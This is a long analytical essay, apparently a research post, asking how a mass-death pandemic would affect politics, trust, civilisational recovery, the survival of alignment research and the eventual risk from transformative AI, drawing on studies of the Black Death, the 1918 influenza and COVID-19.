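The Black Death killed people but left land, tools and buildings intact, so workers became scarce. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Koyama, Johnson and Jedwab find that wages and incomes rose after severe initial disruption, but the rise lasted only in some parts of Europe. In the west, real wages stayed high for about 250 years, and lords gave up many of the labour duties that peasants owed them. In much of the east, lords tightened serfdom, which bound peasants to the land so they could not leave for better pay.

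One explanation is that the reaction depended on how many people died. When workers are scarce, peasants gain more by running away, and lords gain more by hiring their neighbours' runaways. Lords can hold wages down only if they pay for enough guards and all agree not to hire each other's runaways. That agreement may hold if a tenth of the peasants have died, but if half have died, a lord may have to break it or let his crops rot. By this reasoning, workers become freer after a very deadly plague but may end up less free than before after a milder one.

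Records from the German-speaking lands fit this explanation. The places that lost the most people to the plague were more likely to adopt local elections between 1300 and 1500. Their voters gave less support to the anti-democratic Conservative Party in 1871, and less to the Nazis in 1930 and July 1932. The early elections came soon enough after the plague to be plausible effects of it, though a link across nearly six centuries is open to doubt because so much else happened in between.

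In *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, Dittmar and Bosshart put more weight on who held power when the plague arrived. Eastern and western German cities had been developing at a similar pace, although more rulers competed for power in the west. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the eastern cities fell by a third relative to both their earlier trend and the western cities. Local self-government advanced in the west but not in the east.

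This history counts against the idea that mass death always favours tyrants. But medieval peasants in western Europe gained freedom because their lords needed their labour, and workers might be easier to replace after a modern pandemic. A government short of clerks and censors could use AI instead of bargaining with the survivors. Only workers whom AI could not yet replace, such as nurses and electricians, would gain much bargaining power. After a collapse that left no working AI, the full medieval pattern might return, with workers gaining freedom in some places and losing it in others, as eastern European peasants did.

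### Who gets the blame

During the Black Death, Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, tortured some into confessing and massacred whole communities. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) examines why this happened in some cities and not in others. The paper covers 363 Western European cities that had a Jewish community when the plague came, and has death rates for 124 of them. About half of the cities with a Jewish community persecuted it, but cities with higher death rates were less likely to do so.

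Their explanation is that a disaster makes people look for someone to blame, which puts a minority in danger, but also makes survivors more dependent on anyone with useful skills, which protects a minority that has them. Higher death rates protected Jews more in cities where they lent money or served merchants, and less in cities near the sites of earlier accusations against them. The protection was also weaker where the plague arrived in January, April or May, around Epiphany and Easter, when Christians were inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus.

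A simple comparison could mislead if, for example, tolerant cities were also crowded ones where disease spread easily. Jedwab and colleagues therefore checked that the worst-hit cities had not treated Jews differently before 1347. They also used each city's trade links with Messina, the Sicilian port where the plague entered Europe in October 1347, and its date of infection, because the plague was deadlier in its early months. Both help to predict a city's death rate for reasons unrelated to its attitude to Jews. The result held, but it rests on the third of the cities for which both kinds of record survive, and on medieval reports of how many people died.

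The protection came from economic need, so it is weak evidence of trust or tolerance. It also appears only in comparisons between cities, while the plague as a whole set off the worst massacres of Jews in medieval Europe. The hatred lasted for centuries, according to other research that links the sites of these massacres to violence against Jews in twentieth-century Germany.

COVID-19 led to milder forms of the same behaviour. Sri Lanka forced its Muslim minority to cremate their dead, against their religion and the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). Bulgaria quarantined several Roma neighbourhoods and dropped disinfectant on them from aircraft. After an engineered pandemic, people would probably search more fiercely for someone to blame, because someone might actually be responsible.

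### Trust after the 1918 influenza

Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so *Epidemics and Trust*, by Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, estimates it from the attitudes of immigrants' descendants in the United States. Its data come from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Children inherit some of their parents' attitudes, so if the grandchildren of people who left Denmark before 1918 are more trusting than the grandchildren of people who left after it, Danes may have become less trusting in between. The paper makes this comparison for 18 countries, using surveys from 1978 to 2018, to test whether trust fell further where influenza killed more people.

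Each additional death per thousand people in the 1918 influenza pandemic went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share who said that most people can be trusted. The effect was stronger in countries that stayed neutral in the First World War. Influenza killed similar shares of people in neutral and warring countries, but the warring ones censored their newspapers, so Aassve and colleagues suggest that people in neutral countries knew more about how badly their institutions were failing. They think that this failure and the deaths of so many young adults damaged trust more than the temporary avoidance of other people did. The Red Cross reported that sick people in rural Kentucky were starving because their healthy neighbours were too frightened to go near them.

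The survey does not record when a respondent's ancestors emigrated, so the researchers inferred it from birth dates by assuming 25 years between generations. People who emigrated after 1918 had also lived through a world war and its aftermath, and the United States sharply restricted who could enter in the 1920s. The statistical controls may not fully account for these influences.

The result also cannot simply be scaled up to deadlier pandemics. At the same rate, a pandemic that killed 3 per cent of a country would reduce trust by 42 points, more than the share of Americans who now say that most people can be trusted, and one that killed a third would reduce it by more than 460 points, which is impossible. The countries in the study lost at most about 20 people per thousand, and beyond that the effect must level off or even reverse. Aassve and colleagues warn that the effects of one pandemic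 cannot easily be generalised to another. A modern government would also find it much harder to hide the scale of the deaths than the censors of 1918 did. The study still gives some support to MacAskill's expectation of a less trusting culture, for pandemics at the mild end of the range.

### How Germans voted after the influenza

In *Pandemics Change Cities*, Blickle found that German cities with more deaths from the 1918 influenza gave extremist parties a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933, when the Nazis were the country's largest party. These cities had also spent less per person in the decade after the pandemic, especially on services for the young. The link between deaths and extremist voting remained after he controlled for city spending, population and losses in the First World War.

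*The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany* (2024) reached a very different result with finer data. It uses 362 constituencies and 14 elections between 1893 and 1933, while Blickle's figures for influenza deaths covered 25 regions. High-mortality and low-mortality constituencies had followed similar voting trends before the pandemic. From January 1919 they diverged, and the high-mortality ones moved to the left. A constituency at the 75th percentile of mortality gave left-wing parties 1.6 percentage points more of the vote than one at the 25th. The gain lasted until the end of German democracy in 1933.

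Most of those votes came from the right. Moderate socialists and liberals gained, but communists did not, and the extreme right did no better in the worst-hit places. The most likely reason is that people had come to see health as the government's responsibility, and socialists and liberals already had a reputation for caring about it.

The newer study deserves more weight, because it compares many more areas and follows them from before the pandemic. But it had to estimate influenza deaths by subtracting war deaths from total deaths in 1918, and the influenza killed only about 0.5 per cent of Germans. Gains for the left can also help authoritarians indirectly. In Italy, influenza deaths likewise increased the socialist vote, and fear of socialism then helped the fascists to power.

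### Emergency powers during COVID-19

COVID-19 had caused an estimated 27.3 million excess deaths by June 2024, about 0.3 per cent of humanity, according to a figure cited by PHCC, a New Zealand public-health organisation. It is the only pandemic during which researchers tracked democracy country by country as events happened. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 and recorded where emergency measures broke democratic standards, for example by silencing journalists, sidelining parliament or having no end date. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 13 governments committed no violations, while 30 committed minor ones, 57 moderate and 44 major. Violations against the press were the most common, with 98 governments placing major limits on media freedom at some point.

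The number of governments committing major violations then fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later. Courts helped restrain governments in some countries. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled this illegal the next month. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests, but he defied them and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges involved. Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears about democracy had not come true, but warned that many countries still had emergency measures without a time limit.

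Elections mostly continued as well. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, authorities postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule. Every democracy that postponed a vote in the first eight months of 2020 agreed on a new date.

The pandemic seems mainly to have amplified existing trends. Thirty of the 44 major violators were already undemocratic. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of published research, describes work arguing that the pandemic sped up the growth of executive power in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India and Indonesia, where democracy was already weakening. Other studies found no worsening in the Czech Republic or Slovakia, and countries with a stronger rule of law were at less risk. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* points out that the largest declines in one democracy index for 2021 were in Afghanistan,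 Myanmar and Tunisia, and were unrelated to the disease.

Trust also rose in some countries and fell in others. People often rallied behind their government at first, then lost faith if it failed to control the outbreak. A study of epidemics since the 1970s found that weak responses reduced trust in government, and that the effect lasted longest among people who were 18 to 25 at the time. But trust in government rose in the African regions that had the worst Ebola outbreaks, apparently because people there saw public-health measures work. If trust depends on how competent a government looks, a very deadly pandemic would probably reduce it, because hardly any government would look competent while a third of its citizens died.

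That would be about a hundred times the share that COVID-19 killed, and some of the checks that worked in 2020 might not work at all. A court would find it much harder to strike down an emergency decree if the emergency were still severe, many judges had died, and soldiers were delivering food. But a dictatorship also needs staff, and a government that lost a third of its police and tax collectors might lose control of whole provinces instead of becoming more authoritarian. Which outcome is more likely may depend on how much policing and surveillance AI can do by then.

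Countries had a mixed record of cooperation during COVID-19. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, delivered nearly two billion doses, but rich countries bought most of the early supply for themselves, and India stopped most of its vaccine exports in 2021 when its own outbreak worsened. WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the first cases, and they left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to a later annex. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. A far deadlier pandemic might lead governments to regulate AI, take emergency control of AI companies or blame a rival great power for the disease. If governments took as long to agree on AI as they did on the pandemic agreement, they would use up most of the five to ten years by which a pandemic killing a third of every region might delay transformative AI.

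### The case that values would recover

All of this evidence comes from societies that kept functioning. We have only arguments about what would follow a collapse, and OscarD thinks Beckstead and MacAskill were too confident in their conclusions. OscarD expects a recovered civilisation to become democratic eventually, though probably less so than today's world, and to have values about as good as present ones, but is above all uncertain. OscarD's scenario is a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, so each point needs checking before it is applied to a pandemic.

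In response to the fear that a catastrophe would destroy existing democracies, OscarD argues that the places a nuclear winter would hurt least, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. They are far from the likely targets, the ocean keeps them warmer, and they grow more food than they eat. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, also think some southern islands might survive well enough to help restart civilisation elsewhere.

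Isolation also helps in a pandemic, although warmth and distance from missile targets don't matter. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compares 20 island states with populations above 250,000 on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. The same three led in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, which combines 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1 and gives them 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. All three are democracies, so OscarD's conclusion holds for disease as well, at least in theory.

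*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands during COVID-19 and 194.3 elsewhere. More democratic islands ran better border controls and had fewer deaths. Among 36 island jurisdictions in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, those that kept strict border controls for longer had lower excess mortality. Countries with land borders showed no such pattern.

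But China, the largest place that kept the disease out, was a dictatorship. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, studied China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island. The table gives some of the official death rates they collected, as of 18 January 2022.

| Place | Island country? | Democratic government? | Official COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | No | Yes | 0.34 |
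| China | No | No | 0.39 |
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes | 1.08 |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | 10.58 |
| Iceland | Yes | Yes | 12.08 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | 14.58 |
| Cuba | Yes | No | 73.64 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | Yes | 228.44 |
| United States | No | Yes | 254.90 |

Outsiders suspected China of under-reporting deaths, but Baum and Adams think the overall picture is right. The government contained the disease even though it had started in China, which has the longest land border in the world. It used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns of entire regions, which authoritarian rule made easier to sustain. China abandoned the policy in December 2022, and the virus then swept through the country. A government would have much more reason to persist against a disease that killed a third of those it infected.

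Which democracies survive matters more for AI than how many do. If Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were the only rich countries to escape, democracy would survive, but in countries that make no advanced chips and train none of the leading AI systems. If China escaped and the United States did not, an authoritarian state would have most of the world's remaining AI industry. Democracies could also end up with most of it. Taiwan and Japan are island democracies with large chip industries, and both kept their deaths low for the first two years of COVID-19. OscarD's point is therefore good evidence that democracy would survive somewhere, but weak evidence about who would build advanced AI.

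Islands are also vulnerable if they act late. In 1918, influenza killed 19 to 22 per cent of the people of Western Samoa, about 10 per cent in Tahiti and 5 per cent in Fiji, according to *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005). American Samoa, next to Western Samoa, was among at least four places in the South Pacific that delayed the disease or kept it out. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* attributes this mainly to strict quarantine of ships. Keeping borders closed creates other problems. Even Australia and New Zealand would struggle without imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser. Jehn and colleagues add that both countries may look especially safe partly because a small group of researchers has studied them closely.

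### Growth, memory and cooperation

OscarD also expects economic competition to favour democracy. If a collapse left many isolated communities and only some became democracies, the one that industrialised first and spread would matter most. OscarD, relying on *Why Nations Fail*, thinks it would probably be a democracy. To see how often democracy arises, OscarD had an AI model score 74 major civilisations and found about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence.

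Taken at face value, it gives each community about a one in eighteen chance of inventing democracy independently. With 36 communities, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. That community would still have to outgrow or outlast its neighbours, including any dictatorships that catch up by copying old technology. The argument also applies only after a collapse into many small societies. If a pandemic left the large states standing, the strongest of them would get AI without any long contest between institutions.

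Cultural memory of democracy is more likely to help restore it after a pandemic than after a nuclear war. OscarD expects people in Australia and New Zealand to remember democracy and want it back if rebuilding takes tens or hundreds of years, though perhaps not if it takes thousands. A pandemic would leave libraries and parliament buildings intact, and every democratic country would have survivors who had voted, sat on juries and run town councils.

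OscarD's argument about cooperation carries over least well. OscarD expects communities that work together to outlast those that don't over several years, though ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting. Some historical evidence supports this. Jehn and colleagues describe research which found that societies with broader political participation coped better with the cold period that began around 536. A lack of infighting also seems to have helped recovery from the plague of Justinian, which struck in the same century.

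Strangers can bring food or labour during a famine, but during a pandemic they can also spread the disease. Baum and Adams mention a theory that long exposure to infectious disease makes cultures more collectivist, so that people conform to their own group and avoid outsiders. Communities shaped in this way could be loyal and generous to their own members but hostile to everyone else. Tomasik raised the same possibility about survivors of any catastrophe, but a pandemic gives people a practical reason to behave this way. Such behaviour would be bad for AI safety, which needs agreements between countries that have little reason to like each other.

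People who have thought about these questions disagree about the direction of the effect. Someone earlier asked readers of the forum where OscarD posted to imagine 100 worlds like this one, in each of which 90 per cent of people die and technology later recovers completely, and to guess how many would end up with better values than today's and how many with worse. One respondent guessed 55 per cent better and 45 per cent worse, with very high variation. This is one person's guess rather than an estimate, but it is far from Beckstead's and MacAskill's view even though the respondent had considered the same arguments. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether today's values were a lucky accident.

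### When AI arrives before the recovery

The strongest reply to OscarD's post is a comment by Denkenberger, who accepts that democracy and good values would eventually return but points out that this might happen too late. In the meantime, the world could be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime, which might make itself permanent. Even without such a regime, people with temporarily worse values might build those values into advanced AI, which would then preserve them.

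The duration of the political damage is therefore crucial, and it has varied widely in past cases. The number of governments committing major violations over COVID-19 roughly halved within a year. The change in German voting after 1918 lasted until free elections ended. The loss of trust that Aassve and colleagues measured still showed in surveys taken 60 to 100 years later. Hatred of Jews persisted in some German towns for nearly six centuries.

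During a delay of five to ten years, emergency rule might end, but trust would not recover from a loss like the one after 1918. The survivors would build advanced AI while people who had buried their neighbours were still alive, and often still working. Denkenberger's worry about temporary values applies less to a collapse that delayed AI for a century or more. His worry about permanent tyranny applies most if one large authoritarian state keeps the disease out while its rivals collapse, because that state would have the industry to build advanced AI and nobody left to oppose it.

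## Would a collapsed civilisation recover, and what would it remember?

A collapse might delay AI so long that the pandemic's worst political effects faded first. But AI would return only if enough people survived and their descendants rebuilt industry. Most researchers who have tried to estimate the chances expect both. They disagree more about how much those descendants would know about making AI safe.

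### Survival

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, estimated that between 99.999 and 99.9999 per cent of humanity would have to die before the survivors would probably die out too. That would leave between 8,000 and 80,000 people.

She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed. Stored food and other supplies would last some survivors between one and ten years, and by the time they ran out, tens of millions of people would be able to farm, hunt or gather. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. She was nearly as confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war that killed 90 per cent of people and darkened the sky. A pandemic with the same death toll should be easier to survive, because crops would still grow.

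Rodriguez's estimate relies heavily on survivors living in separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, each facing the same risk, the chance would be 92 per cent, but she found it implausible that a million people would have so little chance of surviving.

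Assuming that each group's fate is independent is riskier for a disease than for a drought, because a disease can spread between groups. Rodriguez also worried that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to sustain themselves, which she thought could happen below 100 to 1,000 people. Neither problem looks serious with 830 million survivors, unless the disease kept coming back.

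It is less clear how many deaths would cause a collapse. An expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the world economy to fail if 40 per cent of people die or stop working. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, and several academics at Princeton thought civilisation would probably collapse if half of humanity or even fewer people died. But Rodriguez and most of the experts she consulted expected at least some regions to keep their food, water and power systems running. If the pessimists are right, a pandemic far less deadly than the 90 per cent case could force a second attempt at AI.

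### How long recovery would take

MacAskill puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 per cent, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people. Rodriguez gave a similar estimate, 97 to 99.99 per cent, in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020.

She imagined a world that had lost even farming. Farming began independently in several regions after the climate settled about 11,700 years ago, so she expected survivors to regain it within years. The industrial revolution happened only once, roughly 10,000 years later, and her best guess was that a second one would also take 10,000 years. She then guessed how much everything the survivors inherited would speed up or slow down their recovery.

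| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and surviving objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, including the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

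Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution happened unusually early by luck, her range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Rodriguez's guess about institutions and values has by far the largest effect, and she called it very speculative. It also assumes that much of what Beckstead and MacAskill fear losing would survive. Without that guess, her others give a best-case range of about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

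Her estimate of 97 to 99.99 per cent is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because it assumes that people would recover unless a natural disaster killed everyone first. She calculated it by comparing the recovery time with the rate at which such disasters might happen, which she put at 1 in 870,000 a year. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she also thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

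Jehn, who also worked on the review of island refuges, used historical data to estimate how long each stage of development usually takes. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years. Reaching a complex pre-industrial society took about 2,500 more in 23 regional histories, and industrialisation took another 500 or so. He estimates 5,000 years in all, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He thinks recovery to a pre-industrial society is likely but is quite unsure about anything beyond that.

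Survivors of a pandemic would probably skip most of this. Many would already be farmers, so only the last 500 years of Jehn's timeline would apply. Even that stage could go faster, since China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by copying countries that had already industrialised. Jehn thinks survivors would lack this advantage because no industrial country would be left to copy. But they would have the old world's books and broken machines, which would give them far more to learn from than eighteenth-century Britain had. If industry returned, a reasonable guess is that it would take 50 to 500 years.

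The philosopher Karim Jebari has given a reason to doubt that a collapsed civilisation would recover. In a 2019 talk discussed in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, he pointed out that China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution but never had one, which suggests that Britain was lucky to have one. Michael Aird replied that British industry may have spread too quickly for anyone else to industrialise independently. David Manheim thought that earlier societies mainly lacked the knowledge that such progress was possible. Survivors would have that knowledge because they would remember aircraft and telephones, or at least find their remains.

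A shrinking population could be a more serious obstacle. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay about recent work in population economics, argues that the population might not rebound after a disaster, and that technological progress depends on people. Small groups can even lose skills they already have. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few brilliant pupils to make up for the rest. Rodriguez gives the example of the Torres Islanders of Vanuatu, who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

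These examples show that people may not be able to learn how to make something from the finished object alone. But survivors would also have books, and the world first industrialised with about 830 million people. Groups that had many children would come to outnumber groups that had few, so a worldwide population decline probably wouldn't continue for ever.

### Fuel, metal and chips

The usual reason for doubting recovery is that modern civilisation has already burned the most accessible fuel. Making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes a lot of heat, most of which comes from coal, oil and gas. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Dartnell on whether people could industrialise without them: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He suggested burning wood for heat and using renewable sources for electricity, which would work only for a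 fairly small population. Lall's *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (2015) highlights Dartnell's main example, Brazil, where some blast furnaces run on charcoal. Solar panels would be hard to make in the early stages of recovery.

Coal is less of a problem than oil. Rodriguez points out that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Britain did in 1850, and that survivors could dig there without advanced equipment. That would help only people who lived nearby or could transport the coal. Metal should be easier to find than it was the first time, because cities and rubbish dumps contain huge amounts of smelted metal. Rodriguez is less hopeful about a civilisation that collapsed many times and used up more resources with each attempt to rebuild.

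*Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares resource depletion to an apple tree whose lower branches have already been picked, so that anyone who loses their ladder will struggle to reach the rest. A reader replied that depletion affects whether people recover, but not how well they do afterwards, since by then they have rebuilt the ladder. If that is right, scarce resources would lengthen the delay to AI without making the second attempt at building it more dangerous. They might make it a little safer, since expensive energy would hold back large data centres far more than it would hold back work on alignment theory.

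Advanced chips would be among the last technologies to return. The designer Thomas Thwaites made a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, but it worked for only thirty seconds in total. Even Dartnell's plan for wood and renewable power assumes that survivors could build efficient steam turbines, and he worried that they might forget how. Their descendants could live for generations with railways and electric light but no powerful computers.

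### What would remain of alignment research

MacAskill thinks a long collapse would destroy nearly all of today's alignment research unless someone made a special effort to save it. Most of it exists only as digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which can start to leak after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts may fail after decades of disuse. Even a file that survives is useless without the right software and a working computer, and computers' capacitors and soldered joints also fail with age.

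The files would also lack what researchers had learned from experience, such as which training methods work, why others failed and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. A reader of *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* (A_donor, 2022) thought keeping the experts alive would be much better than having newcomers take over, because newcomers might not be able to learn such intuitions.

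Few people have the skills to do technical AI safety research. Of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025, about 60 would survive a pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people at random, and about six would survive one that killed 99 per cent. They would live on different continents and spend their days finding food. After a century all of them would be dead, so their skills would survive only if they had taught others.

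MacAskill was writing about a collapse after people had built and aligned advanced AI. His points about storage, hardware and unwritten skill apply just as well to a collapse today. But less alignment knowledge could be lost now, because nobody yet has a full solution, and survivors would also have no proof that a solution exists.

One reply to him is that if superintelligent systems existed before the collapse, survivors might keep some running on old hardware for a couple of decades and use their advice to preserve the systems' weights and make new chips. Today's models would help less. Someone with a laptop, a solar panel and a downloaded model could ask it about crop rotation, metalworking or even interpretability, but its answers wouldn't be enough to run a chip factory, and the laptop would eventually fail.

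Another reply, which applies equally well now, is that people could keep copying the field's papers to new devices as the old ones wore out, since the papers take up only a few gigabytes. This requires an unbroken supply of working devices, which might not survive a severe collapse. Paper and other durable media avoid that problem, and A_donor collected rough estimates of how long several of them would last.

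| Medium | Estimated lifetime | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| CD | Perhaps 50 years in good conditions | A CD drive and a computer |
| Paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Knowledge of the language |
| Film in the Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | Access to the archive and equipment to read the film |
| Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data in glass | 10,000 years or more | Very advanced equipment |

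Paper seems the best way to store documents through a collapse of a century or two, since it would last long enough and anyone literate could use it. After a longer collapse, people might no longer understand the language, know where to look or care what the documents said. *Irrecoverable collapse* notes that there has been much more research on making data last for thousands of years than on making it understandable to a society with little technology.

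### Which knowledge would disappear first

One of MacAskill's readers doubted that archives would make much difference, because the most important ideas behind modern AI would fit in a small book. Survivors would have to work hard to apply those ideas, but they would not need the original files. The reader was talking about how to build AI, and may well be right about that. But if those ideas are so easy to preserve, survivors might keep them and lose the research on how to make AI safe.

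Another reader therefore thought how much alignment knowledge people lost mattered less than whether they lost more of it than of the knowledge needed to build AI. There are four simple possibilities.

| What survives | How the second attempt might go |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of knowledge | People continue from about where the field is now, and safety research can advance while they still lack chips |
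| Neither | People rediscover AI and its dangers together, much as happened the first time |
| Only how to build AI | People build powerful systems as soon as they have the chips, with little idea how to control them |
| Only alignment | People have warnings and some theory before they can build anything dangerous, but cannot test most of it |

The third looks the worst, though the reader who raised the question was not sure. Knowing how to build AI would let people start useful safety experiments earlier. If a shortage of computing power kept their systems weak for a long time, those experiments might be worth more than the old alignment papers.

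The basic methods of AI would probably outlast most alignment research. Thousands of textbooks and university courses explain neural networks, and far more people know how to train one than have worked on safety. But the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, while safety researchers publish much of their work. After a century, people might know that large neural networks could learn to do almost anything and that many experts had feared them, but not know in detail how to build them or why the experts were afraid.

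Even that much could be valuable. The commenter on Soares's post suggested that the years that matter begin once people understand the basic shape of advanced AI. If so, a world that kept the right books could have the whole recovery, perhaps several centuries, available for safety work. But a poor society would have little reason to support theorists who studied machines that nobody alive would ever see.

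### Finding the methods again

Losing the old research would matter less if people rediscovered alignment methods along with AI. Some of these methods closely resemble the ones that make AI capable. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward a model for good answers, both to improve its mathematics and to train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who wanted to sell a useful AI system would have good reason to find a method like this.

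A civilisation that had never heard of alignment would also benefit if it trained its models on human writing, as developers do now. The researcher Garriga-Alonso says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that today's models understand human values "fairly innately". But a model can understand human values without acting on them, and nobody knows whether today's methods will work on systems far more capable than people.

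A second attempt might not use the same kind of training, either. AI companies rely heavily on text from the internet, most of which would be gone. Books could replace some of it. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. At 80,000 words each, they would contain about ten trillion words, roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Survivors would have only some of those books and would have to scan them. If they trained AI by trial and error in simulated worlds instead, they would lose the benefit of human writing.

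The value of the old research therefore depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it is mostly practical engineering on existing systems, a second civilisation could redo the work within a few years of building such systems. If it needs the long chain of theory that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, losing the records could delay a solution by decades. Early success with simple methods might also wrongly convince people that they had solved the problem.

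### Knowing what the old world had nearly built

A visiting scholar at Forethought expects people to recover more of the old knowledge than MacAskill does, because they would try so hard. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation that had collapsed, and businesses would have even more to gain. Many of today's richest people guessed early that software, online shopping or AI would become important, whereas anyone who could read the old records would know which technologies were worth investing in. By the time people were close to building advanced AI, they would also have much better tools for reading old disks than earlier generations had. They couldn't recover data that had completely decayed, but with enough effort they could find a great deal that others had overlooked.

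The scholar also thought that people after such a collapse would know early on that their predecessors had built something like human-level AI, which would change the politics of AI and might make it easier to handle. After a pandemic today, people would know only that their predecessors had come close. They could still read that leading researchers had feared human extinction, and discuss what to do before any company had a fortune at stake. Governments had no such chance the first time, because few people took the danger seriously until AI was valuable.

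But the same records would encourage people to build AI. Researchers in the twentieth century spent decades on approaches to AI that failed, and investors repeatedly lost interest. People who already knew that large neural networks worked could avoid those delays and invest in AI as soon as they had computers. The scholar saw that this might make AI progress even faster than it is today, which would leave less time for safety work on capable systems. Faster economic growth in general might help, though, by giving countries less reason to fight over what they had.

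Readers of the old records might not take the warnings about AI seriously either. They would learn that a disease had destroyed the old world before AI could, and might conclude that the people who feared AI had worried about the wrong thing.

Caution would also have to spread very widely to prevent a race. Rodriguez doubted that every group of survivors would reject technology for centuries, because its benefits are obvious and nobody could enforce a worldwide ban without advanced technology. A ban on AI alone would require giving up less, but it would be just as hard to enforce while countries were still rebuilding. Even if nine countries treated the old records as a warning, a tenth could still start a race if it treated them as a reason to invest in AI.

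## Putting the probabilities together

What survivors valued, remembered and agreed on would all affect the chance that their own attempt at advanced AI would end in existential catastrophe. The pandemic would leave humanity safer only if that chance, combined with the risk of anything else going wrong during the delay, were lower than the risk on the present course. MacAskill has built a simple model of a related case.

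### A setback after AI has gone well

In MacAskill's model, humanity gets safely through the arrival of superintelligence, and then a pandemic or a war sets technology back by at least a century. People would have to develop advanced AI and face the alignment problem a second time. He calls the extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill again each time it rolled down.

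Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe in the first transition, and q the chance that a setback follows a successful one. If the second transition is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

p + (1 − p)qp

The second term is the chance that humanity survives the first transition, suffers a setback and then fails at the second. If p and q are both 10 per cent, it adds 0.9 percentage points. For p, MacAskill also tries the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk this century is about 17 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of a setback, the total becomes 18.4 per cent. If setbacks could keep happening, the total risk would be p / (1 − (1 − p)q). A 10 per cent risk per transition and a 50 per cent chance of a setback after each success would then give a total risk of 18 per cent.

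A setback in this model can only add risk, because it makes humanity repeat something it has already survived.

### A setback before transformative AI

A pandemic today would come before the first transition and replace it with a later one. MacAskill's formula does not cover this case, and the adaptation that follows is made here, not taken from him. Let p₁ be the risk from AI without the pandemic, and p₂ the risk from AI in the delayed transition. Let b be the background risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes during the delay, including a permanent failure to recover. After the pandemic, the total risk is

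b + (1 − b)p₂

Without the pandemic it is p₁. The pandemic therefore lowers the total only if

p₂ < (p₁ − b) / (1 − b)

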